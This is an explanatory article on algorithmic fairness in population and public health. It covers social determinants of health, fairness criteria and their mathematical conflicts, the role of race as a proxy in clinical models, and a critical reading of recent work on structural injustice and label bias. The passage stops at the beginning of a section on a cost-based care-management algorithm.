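# Algorithmic fairness in public and population health: building social and environmental conditions into models

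## What are population health and algorithmic fairness?

Population health is the study of how healthy groups of people are, how evenly health is distributed within them, and why. Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning concerned with measuring whether a model treats groups such as races, sexes or neighbourhoods equally, and correcting it when it does not. The two fields overlap when health agencies, hospitals and insurers use predictive models to decide which people and places get attention.

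### Health outside the clinic

Population health covers the health of a whole group, such as everyone in a district, including people who never see a doctor. A doctor treating a child's asthma attack wants to know what is wrong with the child and what will help, whereas a typical question in population health is why one district has twice as many asthma attacks as the next. The usual definition comes from the researchers Kindig and Stoddart. As quoted in *Visual Analytic Tools and Techniques in Population Health and Health Services Research*, it includes a group's health outcomes and their distribution within the group, the determinants of health, and the policies that link those determinants to outcomes. If a country's average life expectancy rises but the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor widens, then by this definition its population health has improved in one respect and worsened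 in another.

The word "population" has more than one meaning in health. Public health agencies, whose job is to prevent disease and promote health, usually mean the people of a place. Health systems and insurers often mean the patients they manage or cover. *Population Medicine, Population Health, and Population Health Management* traces this shift in usage to American healthcare reform after 2007. An expert panel rated candidate definitions for *Seeking Consensus on the Terminology of Value-Based Transformation* but did not reach consensus on any of them. The choice of definition matters for algorithms because an insurer's records don't include people without insurance.

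Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people are born, grow, live, work and age that affect their health. They include physical surroundings, such as air quality, when society shapes who is exposed. The World Health Organization fact sheet *Social determinants of health* (2025) also includes the wider forces behind those conditions, such as economic policy and social norms. It describes a social gradient in which people's health is worse the more deprived their area, the lower their income and the shorter their schooling. Life expectancy differs by as much as 33 years between countries.

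Health equity is the aim of minimising avoidable differences in health and its causes between groups with more and less social advantage. No policy will stop old people from dying at higher rates than young people, but policy could reduce a difference in asthma deaths between two neighbourhoods.

### Five levels, and one disease

The socio-ecological model treats health as the product of influences at nested levels. It developed from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner's work in the 1970s. *Screening and vaccination as determined by the Social Ecological Model* describes a widely used version by McLeroy and colleagues with five levels: individual, interpersonal, organisational, community and public policy. Asthma, which affects around 8% of people in the United States, illustrates how these levels combine to affect health.

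The individual level includes knowledge, attitudes and skills, such as whether a child can use an inhaler properly. The interpersonal level includes family and friends, such as a parent who smokes indoors or a grandmother who notices early wheezing. The organisational level includes schools and clinics. Minority children in the United States are less likely than others to see an asthma specialist or receive asthma education, according to *Advancements in diagnosis, preventive care, and future directions*.

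The community level covers the neighbourhood, including its housing and traffic. *Air Pollution, Asthma and Diet* reports exposure to nitrogen dioxide, a gas from vehicle exhaust, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In census tracts with many poor or non-White residents, 66.4% of people were in the highest quarter of exposure, compared with 20.8% elsewhere in the county.

Public policy shapes neighbourhood conditions through measures such as housing codes, which set out what a landlord must repair, and zoning rules, which determine where a motorway can go. *Environmental justice index and prevalence of asthma and COPD in US neighborhoods* links today's clusters of bad conditions partly to redlining, the former American practice of marking Black and immigrant districts as poor lending risks. Sullivan and Thakur (2020), in *Structural and Social Determinants of Health in Asthma in Developed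 Economies*, found that most studies and interventions addressed conditions such as housing, and fewer addressed the housing policy that produces them.

The levels matter for modelling because a variable at one level can hide causes at another. Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to have had a recent emergency visit for asthma. *The role of housing markets in producing respiratory health disparities* cites a 2019 study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues in which large racial gaps in these visits disappeared once the researchers controlled for the socioeconomic conditions of families and communities. In a model that included race but none of those conditions, race would still have been predictive because it would have served as a proxy, a variable that stands in for something unmeasured.

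### What a risk model is, and what population health does with one

UTICalc, a calculator that American doctors use for feverish children under two, is a simple example of a risk model. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes its first version, from 2018. That version had five yes-or-no inputs: whether the child was under 12 months old, had a fever above 39°C, had another likely source of fever, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, and was Black. The label, meaning the outcome that developers train a model to predict, was a urinary tract infection. A statistical procedure used past records with known outcomes to set a weight for each input. The calculator then applied those weights to a new child's inputs to produce a score, in this case the probability of infection.

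To turn a risk score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold. UTICalc recommended taking urine through a catheter when a child's estimated risk of infection was 2% or higher. At that threshold, the tool caught about 95% of infections and correctly ruled out infection in about 35% of the children who had none. A higher threshold would spare more children the catheter but miss more infections. Every threshold involves a trade-off like this, and where to set it depends on how bad each kind of error is.

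Machine learning can do much more for health than predict illness in one patient. *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health* (Mhasawade, Zhao and Chunara, 2020) sorts this work into four tasks.

Finding causes means learning which biological, social and environmental factors affect health, and how. Association is a poor guide to causation. In simple comparisons, people with more education have lower cardiovascular risk on every factor examined, including weight and cholesterol. Mhasawade and colleagues describe a study that used differences in compulsory schooling laws between American states, which changed how long children stayed in school for reasons unrelated to their health. In that study, education did not improve body mass index or cholesterol.

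The second task is designing interventions. For example, an algorithm can partition a social network to find the groups in which a programme against substance abuse would have the most influence. The third task is predicting outcomes, including hospital readmission, death and events outside the hospital. Raza, Shaban-Nejad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning*, list early warning of outbreaks and forecasts of disease prevalence from local environmental data.

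The fourth is allocating resources. One proposal for donated organs combines a medical priority score with a geographic feasibility score, so that organs can cross regional boundaries.

Fairness tests apply most directly to prediction and allocation, since both produce a score or a decision about somebody. The two are also linked in practice. A health system generally predicts which patients will deteriorate so that it can enrol some of them in a programme with limited places.

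### Three fairness criteria and one example

A fairness test compares a model's behaviour across groups defined by a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the model is required to be fair. In this example, the attribute is the area where a person lives. Two areas have 1,000 residents each, of whom 100 need care in the first area and 200 in the second. A model flags 100 people in each area for a care programme. Of those flagged, 80 need care in the first area and 90 in the second.

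Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates across groups. The model passes, since it flags 10% of residents in both areas.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, a criterion that requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups. The true-positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of people needing care whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people not needing care whom it flags anyway. The model here falls far short of this criterion. It detects 80 of the 100 people who need care in the first area (80%) but 90 of 200 in the second (45%), so it misses more than half of those who need care there.

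Within-group calibration means that predicted risk matches observed frequency in each group separately. If a model gives a set of people a 20% risk of diabetes, about 20 in every 100 should develop it, whichever group they belong to. Real scores do not always meet this standard. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes tended to underestimate risk for Black people and overestimate it for White people.

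The counts in the example give the model's precision, the share of flagged people who need care, which is 80% in the first area and 90% in the second. They are not enough to tell whether the model is calibrated, which depends on the scores behind the flags. If the model gave all 200 flagged people a score of 85%, that score would be too high for the first area and too low for the second. If it gave them 80% in the first area and 90% in the second, their scores would be right, but precision would still differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) distinguishes precision from calibration, which are often confused in discussions of fairness.

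Demographic parity looks weakest in this example. Hardt and colleagues object that a model can satisfy it by selecting well in one group and carelessly in another, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect model, which would flag the 100 people who need care in the first area and the 200 in the second. But this objection depends on the label being right. If a group's recorded need is distorted, an equal selection rate may be a sensible safeguard.

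### Why the criteria conflict

The table shows two attempts to repair the model so that it passes every test. Both change only the second area and leave the first as it is.

| | Flagged | Flagged and needing care | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First area | 100 | 80 | 80% | 2.2% | 80% |
| Second area, original model | 100 | 90 | 45% | 1.3% | 90% |
| Second area, detection and precision matched to the first | 200 | 160 | 80% | 5.0% | 80% |
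| Second area, equalized odds | about 178 | 160 | 80% | 2.2% | 90% |

Matching detection and precision more than doubles the false-positive rate relative to the first area. Matching both error rates pulls precision apart again. Both repairs abandon equal selection. Better engineering would not help, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Chouldechova gives the relation, where p is the share of the group that needs care:

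false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

The first factor is 1/9 in the first area and 1/4 in the second. Because it differs, the model cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both areas unless it produces no false positives or detects nobody.

Chouldechova was writing about criminal justice, where the conflict first drew wide attention. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, but 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so the score could not satisfy both kinds of equality.

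Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They required scores to be calibrated within each group, and the average score to be equal across groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not. A model can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of the outcome. It can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal.

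In a calibrated model, a group's scores must average p, the share of the group that needs care. Let y be the average score among people who need care and x the average among those who do not. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The factor p/(1 − p) is again 1/9 in one area and 1/4 in the other. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the model makes no errors.

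Calibrated scores can still go with equal error rates. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that the theorem concerns scores, while equalized odds usually concerns yes-or-no decisions. The last row of the table is an example. Suppose the model scores flagged people at 80% in the first area and 90% in the second, and everyone else at 2.2% and 4.9%. Those scores are calibrated in both areas, and a 50% threshold gives both the same detection rate and the same false-positive rate. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, write that a well-calibrated model can never do this at a single threshold when outcome rates differ, which is too strong. But the model cannot also have equal precision, or equal average scores among those who need care (64% and 73% here). Real scores seldom give equal error rates at a single threshold, and Hardt and colleagues reach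 equalized odds by setting a different threshold for each group, sometimes with an element of chance.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a further weakness of error rates, which is that they depend on who is in the group as well as on how the model treats them. If 500 healthy people whom no model would flag moved into the second area, its false-positive rate would fall, but nobody already living there would be better off. A gap in error rates is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not by itself show that anyone was treated unfairly.

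### When a score rations

How much this matters depends on what happens to people who score above the threshold. Paulus and Kent call a prediction "polar" when one end of the scale is clearly better for the person scored. For example, a defendant wants a low reoffending score, and a patient waiting for a kidney wants a high priority score. When a doctor and patient are choosing between two treatments, by contrast, both want an accurate prediction because neither benefits from a score that is too high or too low. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness criteria apply only to polar decisions, because only those involve competing claims, but that biased data and poor performance in a subgroup are problems for all predictions.

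Suppose the 200 flags in the worked example are places in a programme that every flagged person would want. The original model leaves out 20 people who need care in the first area and 110 in the second. Equalized odds would need about 278 places, and matched detection and precision would need 300. With only 200, giving more places to one area leaves fewer for the other, so choosing between fairness criteria also means choosing who goes without. Greater accuracy does not settle who should get a place. *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* gives the example of ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, where allocating by a perfect forecast would put the young ahead of the old, and presumably women ahead of men, if every year of life counts the same.

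UTICalc is a different case because no parent wants an unnecessary catheter or a missed infection. In 2022 its developers removed race from the inputs and added the duration of fever and any history of infection. Anderson and colleagues found that the new version detected infections more equally in Black and other children. With the new version, 27 of 112 Black children gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

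Anderson and colleagues then estimated the benefit of the resulting care, taking into account costs such as those of testing and treatment, and found almost no overall change. They conclude that fairer predictions did not bring fairer outcomes, but their figures are less decisive. The estimated gap in benefit between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068 on a scale where average benefit was about 0.95, though the change was not statistically significant. A safer conclusion is that equal detection does not guarantee equal benefit, so benefit has to be measured separately.

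The two kinds of decision can be hard to separate. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to set drug doses, where accuracy is the only goal, and to place patients on transplant lists, where moving one patient up makes another wait longer.

### Data about people and data about places

Much of the information used in population health is about places. Individual-level data record facts about one person, such as age, income or a diagnosis. An area-level variable describes a place and has the same value for everyone who lives there. Examples include air pollution, median income and a deprivation index, which combines several social and economic measures into one score.

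Many studies combine data about individuals with data about the areas where they live. *Multi-Level Socioenvironmental Contributors to Childhood Asthma in New York City* used survey answers about 1,959 children and their homes, and added figures for each child's postcode area, including income inequality, gentrification and racial gaps in education and employment. Children from the same postcode had identical neighbourhood figures, even if all their survey answers differed.

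The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring facts about individuals from patterns among groups. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* summarises the classic demonstration, a 1950 study by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. American states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, even though foreign-born people were less likely to be literate. One explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

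*Bats, bugs, and babies* uses an invented dataset of sixteen people in four groups to show how much the correlation between two variables can differ between groups and individuals. The correlation is 0.998 across the group averages but −0.07, or almost none, across the individuals. Within each group, people with more of one variable tend to have less of the other. The group averages don't show this, so it would be a mistake to infer the individual pattern from them. The opposite mistake, inferring how groups behave from a pattern among individuals, is called the atomistic fallacy.

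Researchers often have only group data to work with. *A Literature Review of the Effects of Air Pollution on COVID-19* found that only 5 of 139 studies used data on individuals. Area-level variables are legitimate in themselves, and the ecological fallacy arises only when researchers wrongly infer something about individuals from group data. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* argues that the term "ecological fallacy" has become shorthand for distrust of any area-level measure, even in studies that don't make this error. Multilevel models, which estimate the effects of person and place together, can test whether a neighbourhood affects its residents' health beyond the effects of their own circumstances.

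Whether a neighbourhood measure is suitable depends on what it is meant to represent. Pollution measured across a neighbourhood is a reasonable estimate of the air its residents breathe. Average income is a much rougher guide to what one household earns, and a model that treats it as household income will mistake a poor family in a prosperous neighbourhood for a prosperous one. Raza and colleagues warn that such substitutions, which are common where personal data are missing, are likely to make algorithms less fair.

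## Why do population-health researchers want models to represent social conditions?

Social conditions cause much of the illness that health models predict. Mhasawade and colleagues cite meta-analyses that attribute 25% to 60% of deaths in the United States in any given year to social factors.

Population-health researchers want models to represent social conditions mainly for reasons of fairness. They argue that a model can treat racial groups equally and still fail the people whose circumstances are worst, and that nobody will notice if the data leave those circumstances out. The effect of social conditions on health is not by itself a reason to put housing or income into a model. Bad housing may harm the heart by raising blood pressure, for example, but a model that already has the patient's blood pressure may predict just as well without housing data. The early versions of the fairness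 argument, from 2020 and 2021, relied on reasoning and invented scenarios, and the data that came later are still limited.

### Where bias enters

In 2021 the same three researchers expanded their survey of machine learning in population health into a longer argument about fairness. They adapted a diagram by Mitchell and colleagues that distinguishes four versions of the world: as it should and could be, as it is, as the data record it, and as the model represents it. Injustice creates the gap between the first two. Unrepresentative samples and measurement errors make the data differ from the real world, and the choice of question and of outcome to optimise makes the model differ from the data.

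Asthma can illustrate how social conditions affect a model. Housing policy put some children next to motorways, so more of them have asthma than would in a fairer city. Some of these children have no regular doctor, so nobody records their asthma. A developer then trains a model to predict hospital admissions, but admissions leave out children who are ill at home. A fairness test that compares the model's predictions with recorded admissions can't count the undiagnosed children or assess whether anyone should be living beside a motorway.

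The researchers place algorithmic fairness at the last step of the chain. This is slightly too simple, because some fairness methods reweight or alter the data before training, though none addresses the first step. The researchers worry that doctors will trust a model certified as fair and stop looking for bias elsewhere. The choice of outcome alone can do great damage, as when the developers of a care-management algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. Similarly, Ghassemi and Nsoesie (2022) write in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* that machine learning has traditionally treated data and labels as objective truth, whereas health data reflect a long history of discrimination.

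### Equal by race, unequal by income

In the researchers' first scenario, a model predicts an outcome such as heart disease from a patient's race and clinical condition. Its developers make it satisfy demographic parity, so it selects Black and non-Black patients at equal rates. The data leave out education, income and neighbourhood, for which race is partly a proxy. Equal selection rates would not narrow the gap between poorer and richer Black patients.

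An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30% of poorer people and 10% of richer people develop heart disease, whatever their race. Poorer people make up 70% of Black patients and 30% of white patients. The two racial groups are the same size and have similar clinical records. Without income data, a model can do no better than assign each patient the average risk for their racial group, which is 24% for Black patients (0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10%) and 16% for white patients.

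| | Actual risk | Score using race but not income | Score after equalising by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer Black patient | 30% | 24% | 20% |
| Richer Black patient | 10% | 24% | 20% |
| Poorer white patient | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Richer white patient | 10% | 16% | 20% |

The model that uses race is calibrated within each racial group, yet it gives a richer Black patient more than twice the right score and a poorer white patient about half of it. If the developers force scores to be equal across races, everyone gets 20%. The model then passes demographic parity but understates the risk of every poorer patient by a third. A model with income data would get all four rows right but would fail demographic parity, because any threshold between 10% and 30% would select 70% of Black patients and 30% of white patients.

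Real cases are less extreme. Blood pressure, weight and smoking history usually reflect part of the effect of poverty, so a model with good clinical data would already partly distinguish these patients.

Group averages have also hidden disparities in practice. Mhasawade's team cites a study of prenatal care in California that compared 1994–1995 with 1999–2001. Federal and state policies improved the health of pregnant women on average, but disparities between income groups persisted.

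### Fair among the insured

In the other scenario, developers check that an algorithm for recommending treatment is fair by race, but everyone in their data has health insurance. Insurance affects which treatment people get, so a relationship between treatment and health among insured patients may not hold for uninsured patients. For example, an insured patient with diabetes may fill every prescription, while an uninsured patient makes one month's supply last for two. The drug's measured benefit in insured patients is then a poor guide to its benefit in uninsured ones.

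Leaving uninsured people out of the data can also hide a racial gap. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white residents of a town need treatment, and 70 of the Black residents and 90 of the white residents have insurance. If a model detects 80% of the insured patients in each group, an auditor who had only the insurer's records would report no gap. But the model finds only 56 of the 100 Black residents, compared with 72 of the 100 white residents.

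The researchers suggest statistical methods for transferring results from one population to another, and they ask developers to at least count who is in the data. Counting is more dependable, because the statistical methods need some information about the uninsured, and even a perfect model can't flag people who never enter the system.

Both scenarios are thought experiments. They show that a model can pass a fairness test and still leave a health gap in place, but not how often this happens or how large the gap tends to be.

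### What race stands for

In the heart-disease example, race predicted disease only because income was missing. Many epidemiologists argue that race in real health data often works this way, and that much of what it records is exposure to racism. They are concerned with structural racism, the laws, institutions and social forces that together produce racial inequality, whether or not anyone intends it. Robinson, Renson and Naimi (2020), in *Teaching Yourself about Structural Racism Will Improve Your Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who applies machine learning to health should study structural racism, because researchers in almost every area of health need that knowledge for their findings to generalise.

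Models that represent social conditions may generalise better to new places. If most Black residents of one city live beside motorways, a model trained there will associate being Black with a higher risk of asthma. It will then overestimate Black patients' risk in a city where most of them live away from motorways. A model trained on traffic pollution has a better chance of working in both cities. This is a prediction, and Robinson and colleagues made their case for it in a commentary, not an experiment.

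Biology does not explain well what a race variable measures. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in 2023 that race is not a scientifically valid measure of human genetic variation. Mhasawade and colleagues break race into several components, including parents' genetics, family culture, social attitudes to appearance, and economic circumstances in childhood and later life. A single race variable combines all of these, so it does not separate economic circumstances, which policy can change, from parents' genetics, which nobody can change.

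The equation that doctors use to estimate kidney function shows how a proxy can cause harm. Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle activity, from the blood, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. People with more muscle also have higher levels, and the equation's developers used race to adjust for this, but race turned out to be a bad measure of muscle. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* notes that the adjustment overestimated kidney function in Black patients, which could delay their treatment.

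Removing the adjustment also has drawbacks. The health-services researcher Melissa Garrido points out that Black patients may then reach specialists sooner, but fewer of them will qualify for certain medications or as kidney donors. She also describes a calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a Caesarean. It predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women than for white women, which made unnecessary Caesareans more likely.

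Deleting the race column from a dataset does not remove all the information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A developer could also try to delete every proxy for race, but *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that it is far from obvious what counts as one. Postcode and income correlate with race, but they also carry information about people's circumstances that a health model may need.

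A model sometimes works better for Black patients when it includes race. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes an algorithm that became better at identifying Black participants at high risk of cancer when it included race. Including race helped because of the quality of family-history data. If Black patients' records more often omit a relative's cancer, a record of "no family history" is weaker evidence that they are at low risk, and a model that includes race can account for the difference.

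Researchers disagree about how models should handle race and racism. In an editorial summarised by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) Center for Health Justice (2026), the Center's founding director and colleagues advise against using race as a predictor except in research explicitly about race or racism. They would still use it to check whether a sample is representative, and they warn against treating socioeconomic status as a substitute for racism. A rich Black patient can still face discrimination in a clinic, and an income variable would miss it. Fields, in *Governance for anti-racist AI in healthcare*, proposes adding racism-related stress to psychiatric algorithms for Black Americans.

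Others would keep race as a marker of social risk. The Lown Institute's *Racism impacts health* quotes Chokshi, Foote and Morse, who argue that exposure to racism has biological consequences even though race is a social construct. Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) object in *The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise* that rigid racial categories reflect American usage, fit Europe poorly and leave out the experience of mixed-race people.

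Much of this disagreement depends on how well social conditions are measured. Race is useful in a model to the extent that the conditions it stands in for are missing or badly recorded, so the case for dropping it strengthens as data on those conditions improve.

### A test for social determinants

Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that fairness research has concentrated on discrimination by attributes such as race and sex and has neglected structural injustice, in which social practices and environments compound past wrongs. The field's standard datasets encourage this neglect. Adult, a dataset long used to test fairness methods, contains no addresses. A newer software package for building similar datasets from census records drops the address for every task but one.

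Tang and colleagues define a social determinant by three conditions, which they apply to five variables. The variable must describe a context, such as a neighbourhood or an institution, so that everyone in it has the same value. Social forces, such as policy or investment, must substantially shape how the variable differs between contexts. Finally, if the variable summarises a group of people, the group's boundaries must not derive from its members' own characteristics.

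| Variable | Describes a context? | Shaped by social forces? | Independent boundaries? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Sensitive attribute |
| Postcode | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial composition of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a sensitive attribute |
| Racial composition of a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
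| School funding per pupil in a postcode area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

A postcode fails because it is only a proxy for conditions that a government can improve, such as school funding and air quality. The two rows on racial composition differ only in their boundaries. Officials drew redlining maps according to the race of the residents, whereas postal routes had nothing to do with race.

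The condition about boundaries is the hardest to apply. School districts and city limits have sometimes followed racial lines without anyone saying so, and families choose homes with these boundaries in mind, so independence is often a matter of degree.

The definition is also narrower than the usual one. Tang and colleagues would not count a person's own income and schooling, because these are individual attributes, even though they are part of the conditions in which people live. Of the three missing variables in the heart-disease scenario, only neighbourhood would qualify.

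### Same race and sex, different places

To support their argument, Tang and colleagues compared African American women in different parts of California, using 2023 census records and the US Area Deprivation Index. Median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness test by race and sex would put all these women in one group.

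The comparison is partly circular because the deprivation index includes residents' income, so areas with high scores are bound to contain more people on low incomes. The figures show how much circumstances vary among people of the same race and sex, but they are not evidence that living in a deprived area made anyone poorer.

Tang and colleagues tested the central claim more directly in a second analysis of census data. They trained models to predict income and then enforced demographic parity by race. With XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees, the largest gap between racial groups in predicted high incomes fell from 14.0 to 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy hardly changed. But when they divided the results by deprivation, the gap was 4.4 points in the least deprived areas, 8.9 in the middle group and 9.8 in the most deprived.

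Adding the deprivation index to the model's inputs did not help. The overall gap was again 2.5 points, and the gap in the most deprived areas was 12.9 points. In those areas, the model predicted a high income for 50.4% of African American residents and 37.6% of Asian residents. Gaps like this can disappear from the overall figures when racial groups live in different places, because a group with low rates in deprived areas can make up the difference if more of its members live in prosperous areas.

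This is the paper's best evidence that a model can pass a test by race overall and do much worse within particular kinds of place. However, the task was predicting income, not health, and Tang and colleagues give no margins of error, which matters if some groups were small. The gap also did not always grow with deprivation. For one version of another method, it was 4.8 points in the most deprived areas, slightly smaller than elsewhere. Still, the results support the paper's advice to break down a model's results by social determinants, and not to assume that adding them as inputs will make the model fair.

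### Five years' difference in breast screening

The health evidence comes from OSF HealthCare, an American health system that serves urban and rural communities. Tang and colleagues analysed about 54,000 screening mammograms from around 45,000 patients between 2012 and 2022. Among White women, those in the most deprived quarter of the index's range had their first screening on average more than three years later than those in the least deprived quarter, and the medians differed by nearly five years. OSF uses the same screening guideline everywhere, so differences in official advice can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues suggest transport and access to care as possible reasons.

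Other explanations are possible. The records contain about 1.2 mammograms per patient over eleven years, far fewer than regular screening would produce, so some "first" screenings may just be the first that the system recorded. If women in the deprived areas were older to begin with, their first recorded screening would also tend to come at a later age. Women who never had a mammogram are missing from the records, as the uninsured were in the earlier scenario.

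Tang and colleagues then simulated what might happen if the gap closed. They created 100,000 simulated people in each of two regions, one rich and one poor, and used national incidence rates to determine whether and when each person developed breast cancer. They allocated 10,000 screenings, drawing each person's age at first screening from the OSF records. A screening counted as an early detection if it came at or before the onset of cancer, because they assumed reliable periodic screening would follow.

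When all 10,000 screenings were in the poor region, the simulation produced an average of 1,367 early detections with that region's existing pattern of screening ages and 1,461, about 7% more, with the rich region's pattern. An increase was expected, because people who start screening earlier are more likely to start before any cancer begins.

Only the size of the gain in the simulation is informative, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, the simulation counts a cancer as detected early if the woman has her first mammogram at 45 and the cancer begins when she is 80. It also includes no actual policy, such as a new clinic or bus route, that would make women attend sooner. Tang and colleagues say the results do not support causal claims about structural barriers. The 94 extra detections illustrate the argument but are not a forecast of what a health system could achieve.

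### The admissions theorem

Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about race-based quotas in college admissions. In their model there is a rich region and a poor one, students' preparation depends only on where they live, and minority students are more concentrated in the poor region. According to the theorem, if a college reserves extra places for minority students, non-minority students from the poor region will need higher scores than minority students from the rich one, despite their worse schooling, unless the gap in preparation between the regions is large enough. Tang and colleagues conclude that this harm becomes more likely as the regions become more equal. Their conclusion depends on the college admitting the same share of a racial group's applicants from each region, which does not follow from their stated assumptions. Under an ordinary quota, with one cut-off score for each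 racial group, non-minority students from the poor region would face the higher cut-off however unequal the regions were. The theorem does show, in a simplified model, that help based on race alone can miss people who share the same disadvantages, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

### Is deprivation just another sensitive attribute?

Tang and colleagues want to find the conditions that put people in different positions in the first place. These conditions can affect members of one racial group very differently and members of several groups in much the same way. Some may object that social determinants need no special treatment, since an engineer could apply the usual fairness methods to groups defined by deprivation instead of race, or use techniques that keep a model working when the population changes. Tang and colleagues reply that those methods aim to remove a measured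 gap between groups, not to find the conditions behind it.

The objection is mathematically correct. Tang and colleagues themselves propose Social Determinant Parity, a measure that compares outcomes across levels of deprivation or access to services. They describe it as a counterpart to demographic parity, and the basic calculation is the same, applied to a different column of data.

The researchers' reply is stronger on how to respond to a gap between districts. If asthma is twice as common in a polluted district, a model that predicts equal risk everywhere is wrong, and relying on it would leave that district with too little help. The right response to the difference in asthma rates is to clean the air, and equalising the predictions would only hide the problem. If the model misses more cases in the polluted district, however, an engineer can treat that difference in errors in much the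 same way as one between races.

### Does the effect of race already include the neighbourhood?

Researchers who study fairness through cause and effect raise another objection. If race affects where people live, and where they live affects their health, then a full account of the effect of race already includes the effect of the neighbourhood. Tang and colleagues answer that such an account compares people of different races but does not estimate what would happen if the neighbourhood changed. They add that many social determinants are not consequences of race.

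Population-health researchers are right to want models to represent social and environmental conditions, because these can cause disease even when they don't contribute to an effect of race. Suppose two districts have the same racial mix, but only one has polluted air that causes asthma. Black and white residents are equally likely to breathe it, so race has no effect on asthma through the air. The pollution could still cause every extra case in that district, and a study of the effect of race would miss it.

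Tang and colleagues go too far when they write that race is not a plausible cause of environmental conditions. A person's race doesn't cause pollution in a neighbourhood, but it can affect which neighbourhood that person lives in, as their own account of redlining shows. Where it does, tracing the effect of race on health through the neighbourhood describes a real pathway. They accept that their proposal does not conflict in principle with causal approaches to fairness, and that researchers could use the two together.

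Researchers also disagree about whether "the effect of race" is a well-defined quantity. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes both sides. Some epidemiologists hold that a cause must be something an experimenter could change, at least in principle, and that race does not qualify. Experimenters can, however, change the race stated on a job application or assigned to a fictitious patient to measure how employers or doctors respond. Other researchers reject the idea that a cause must be changeable.

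School funding and air quality avoid part of this problem because governments do change them. However, Mhasawade and colleagues note that causal methods often assume a treatment comes in only one version, which is rarely true of social conditions. For example, extra school funding might pay for smaller classes or a new sports hall, which could have quite different effects on health.

### Audit or input?

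Decision-makers can also use social data to hide discrimination. Tang and colleagues warn of "proxy laundering", the deliberate use of a neighbourhood measure as a lawful substitute for race. They recommend measuring how strongly each social determinant correlates with sensitive attributes and checking whether conclusions hold when researchers redraw area boundaries. If a correlation is too strong, developers should use larger areas, replace or remove the variable, or justify keeping it.

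In a segregated city, the conditions that do most to produce racial gaps in health will often be the ones that correlate most strongly with race. A developer who removed them from a model because of that correlation would fail to see the injustice that the audit was meant to find, so it will often be better to justify keeping them.

Tang and colleagues would also restrict social determinants to audits of whole places or institutions, and use them in decisions about individuals only with a clear, documented justification. Mhasawade's team wants social conditions inside prediction models as well. A health system can audit a model by deprivation with little more than its patients' postcodes and a published index. But to score a patient using deprivation, it needs evidence that this makes the score more accurate, and a reason why that patient should gain or lose a place in a programme because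 of where they live.

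## What goes wrong when health data misstate who is in need?

As the asthma example showed, fairness methods can't help much if a model's label is the wrong one or the people who matter are missing from its data. Both problems have affected real health decisions. Some labels record how much care people received instead of how much they needed, and some datasets include too few of the people at greatest risk.

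### Spending as a measure of sickness

Label bias arises when a model's label understates one group's needs compared with another's. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) investigated the best-known case, a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

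Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, but the researchers got this one's inputs, scores and label, along with patients' medical records, through a large academic hospital. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the results do not come from leaving out uninsured people.

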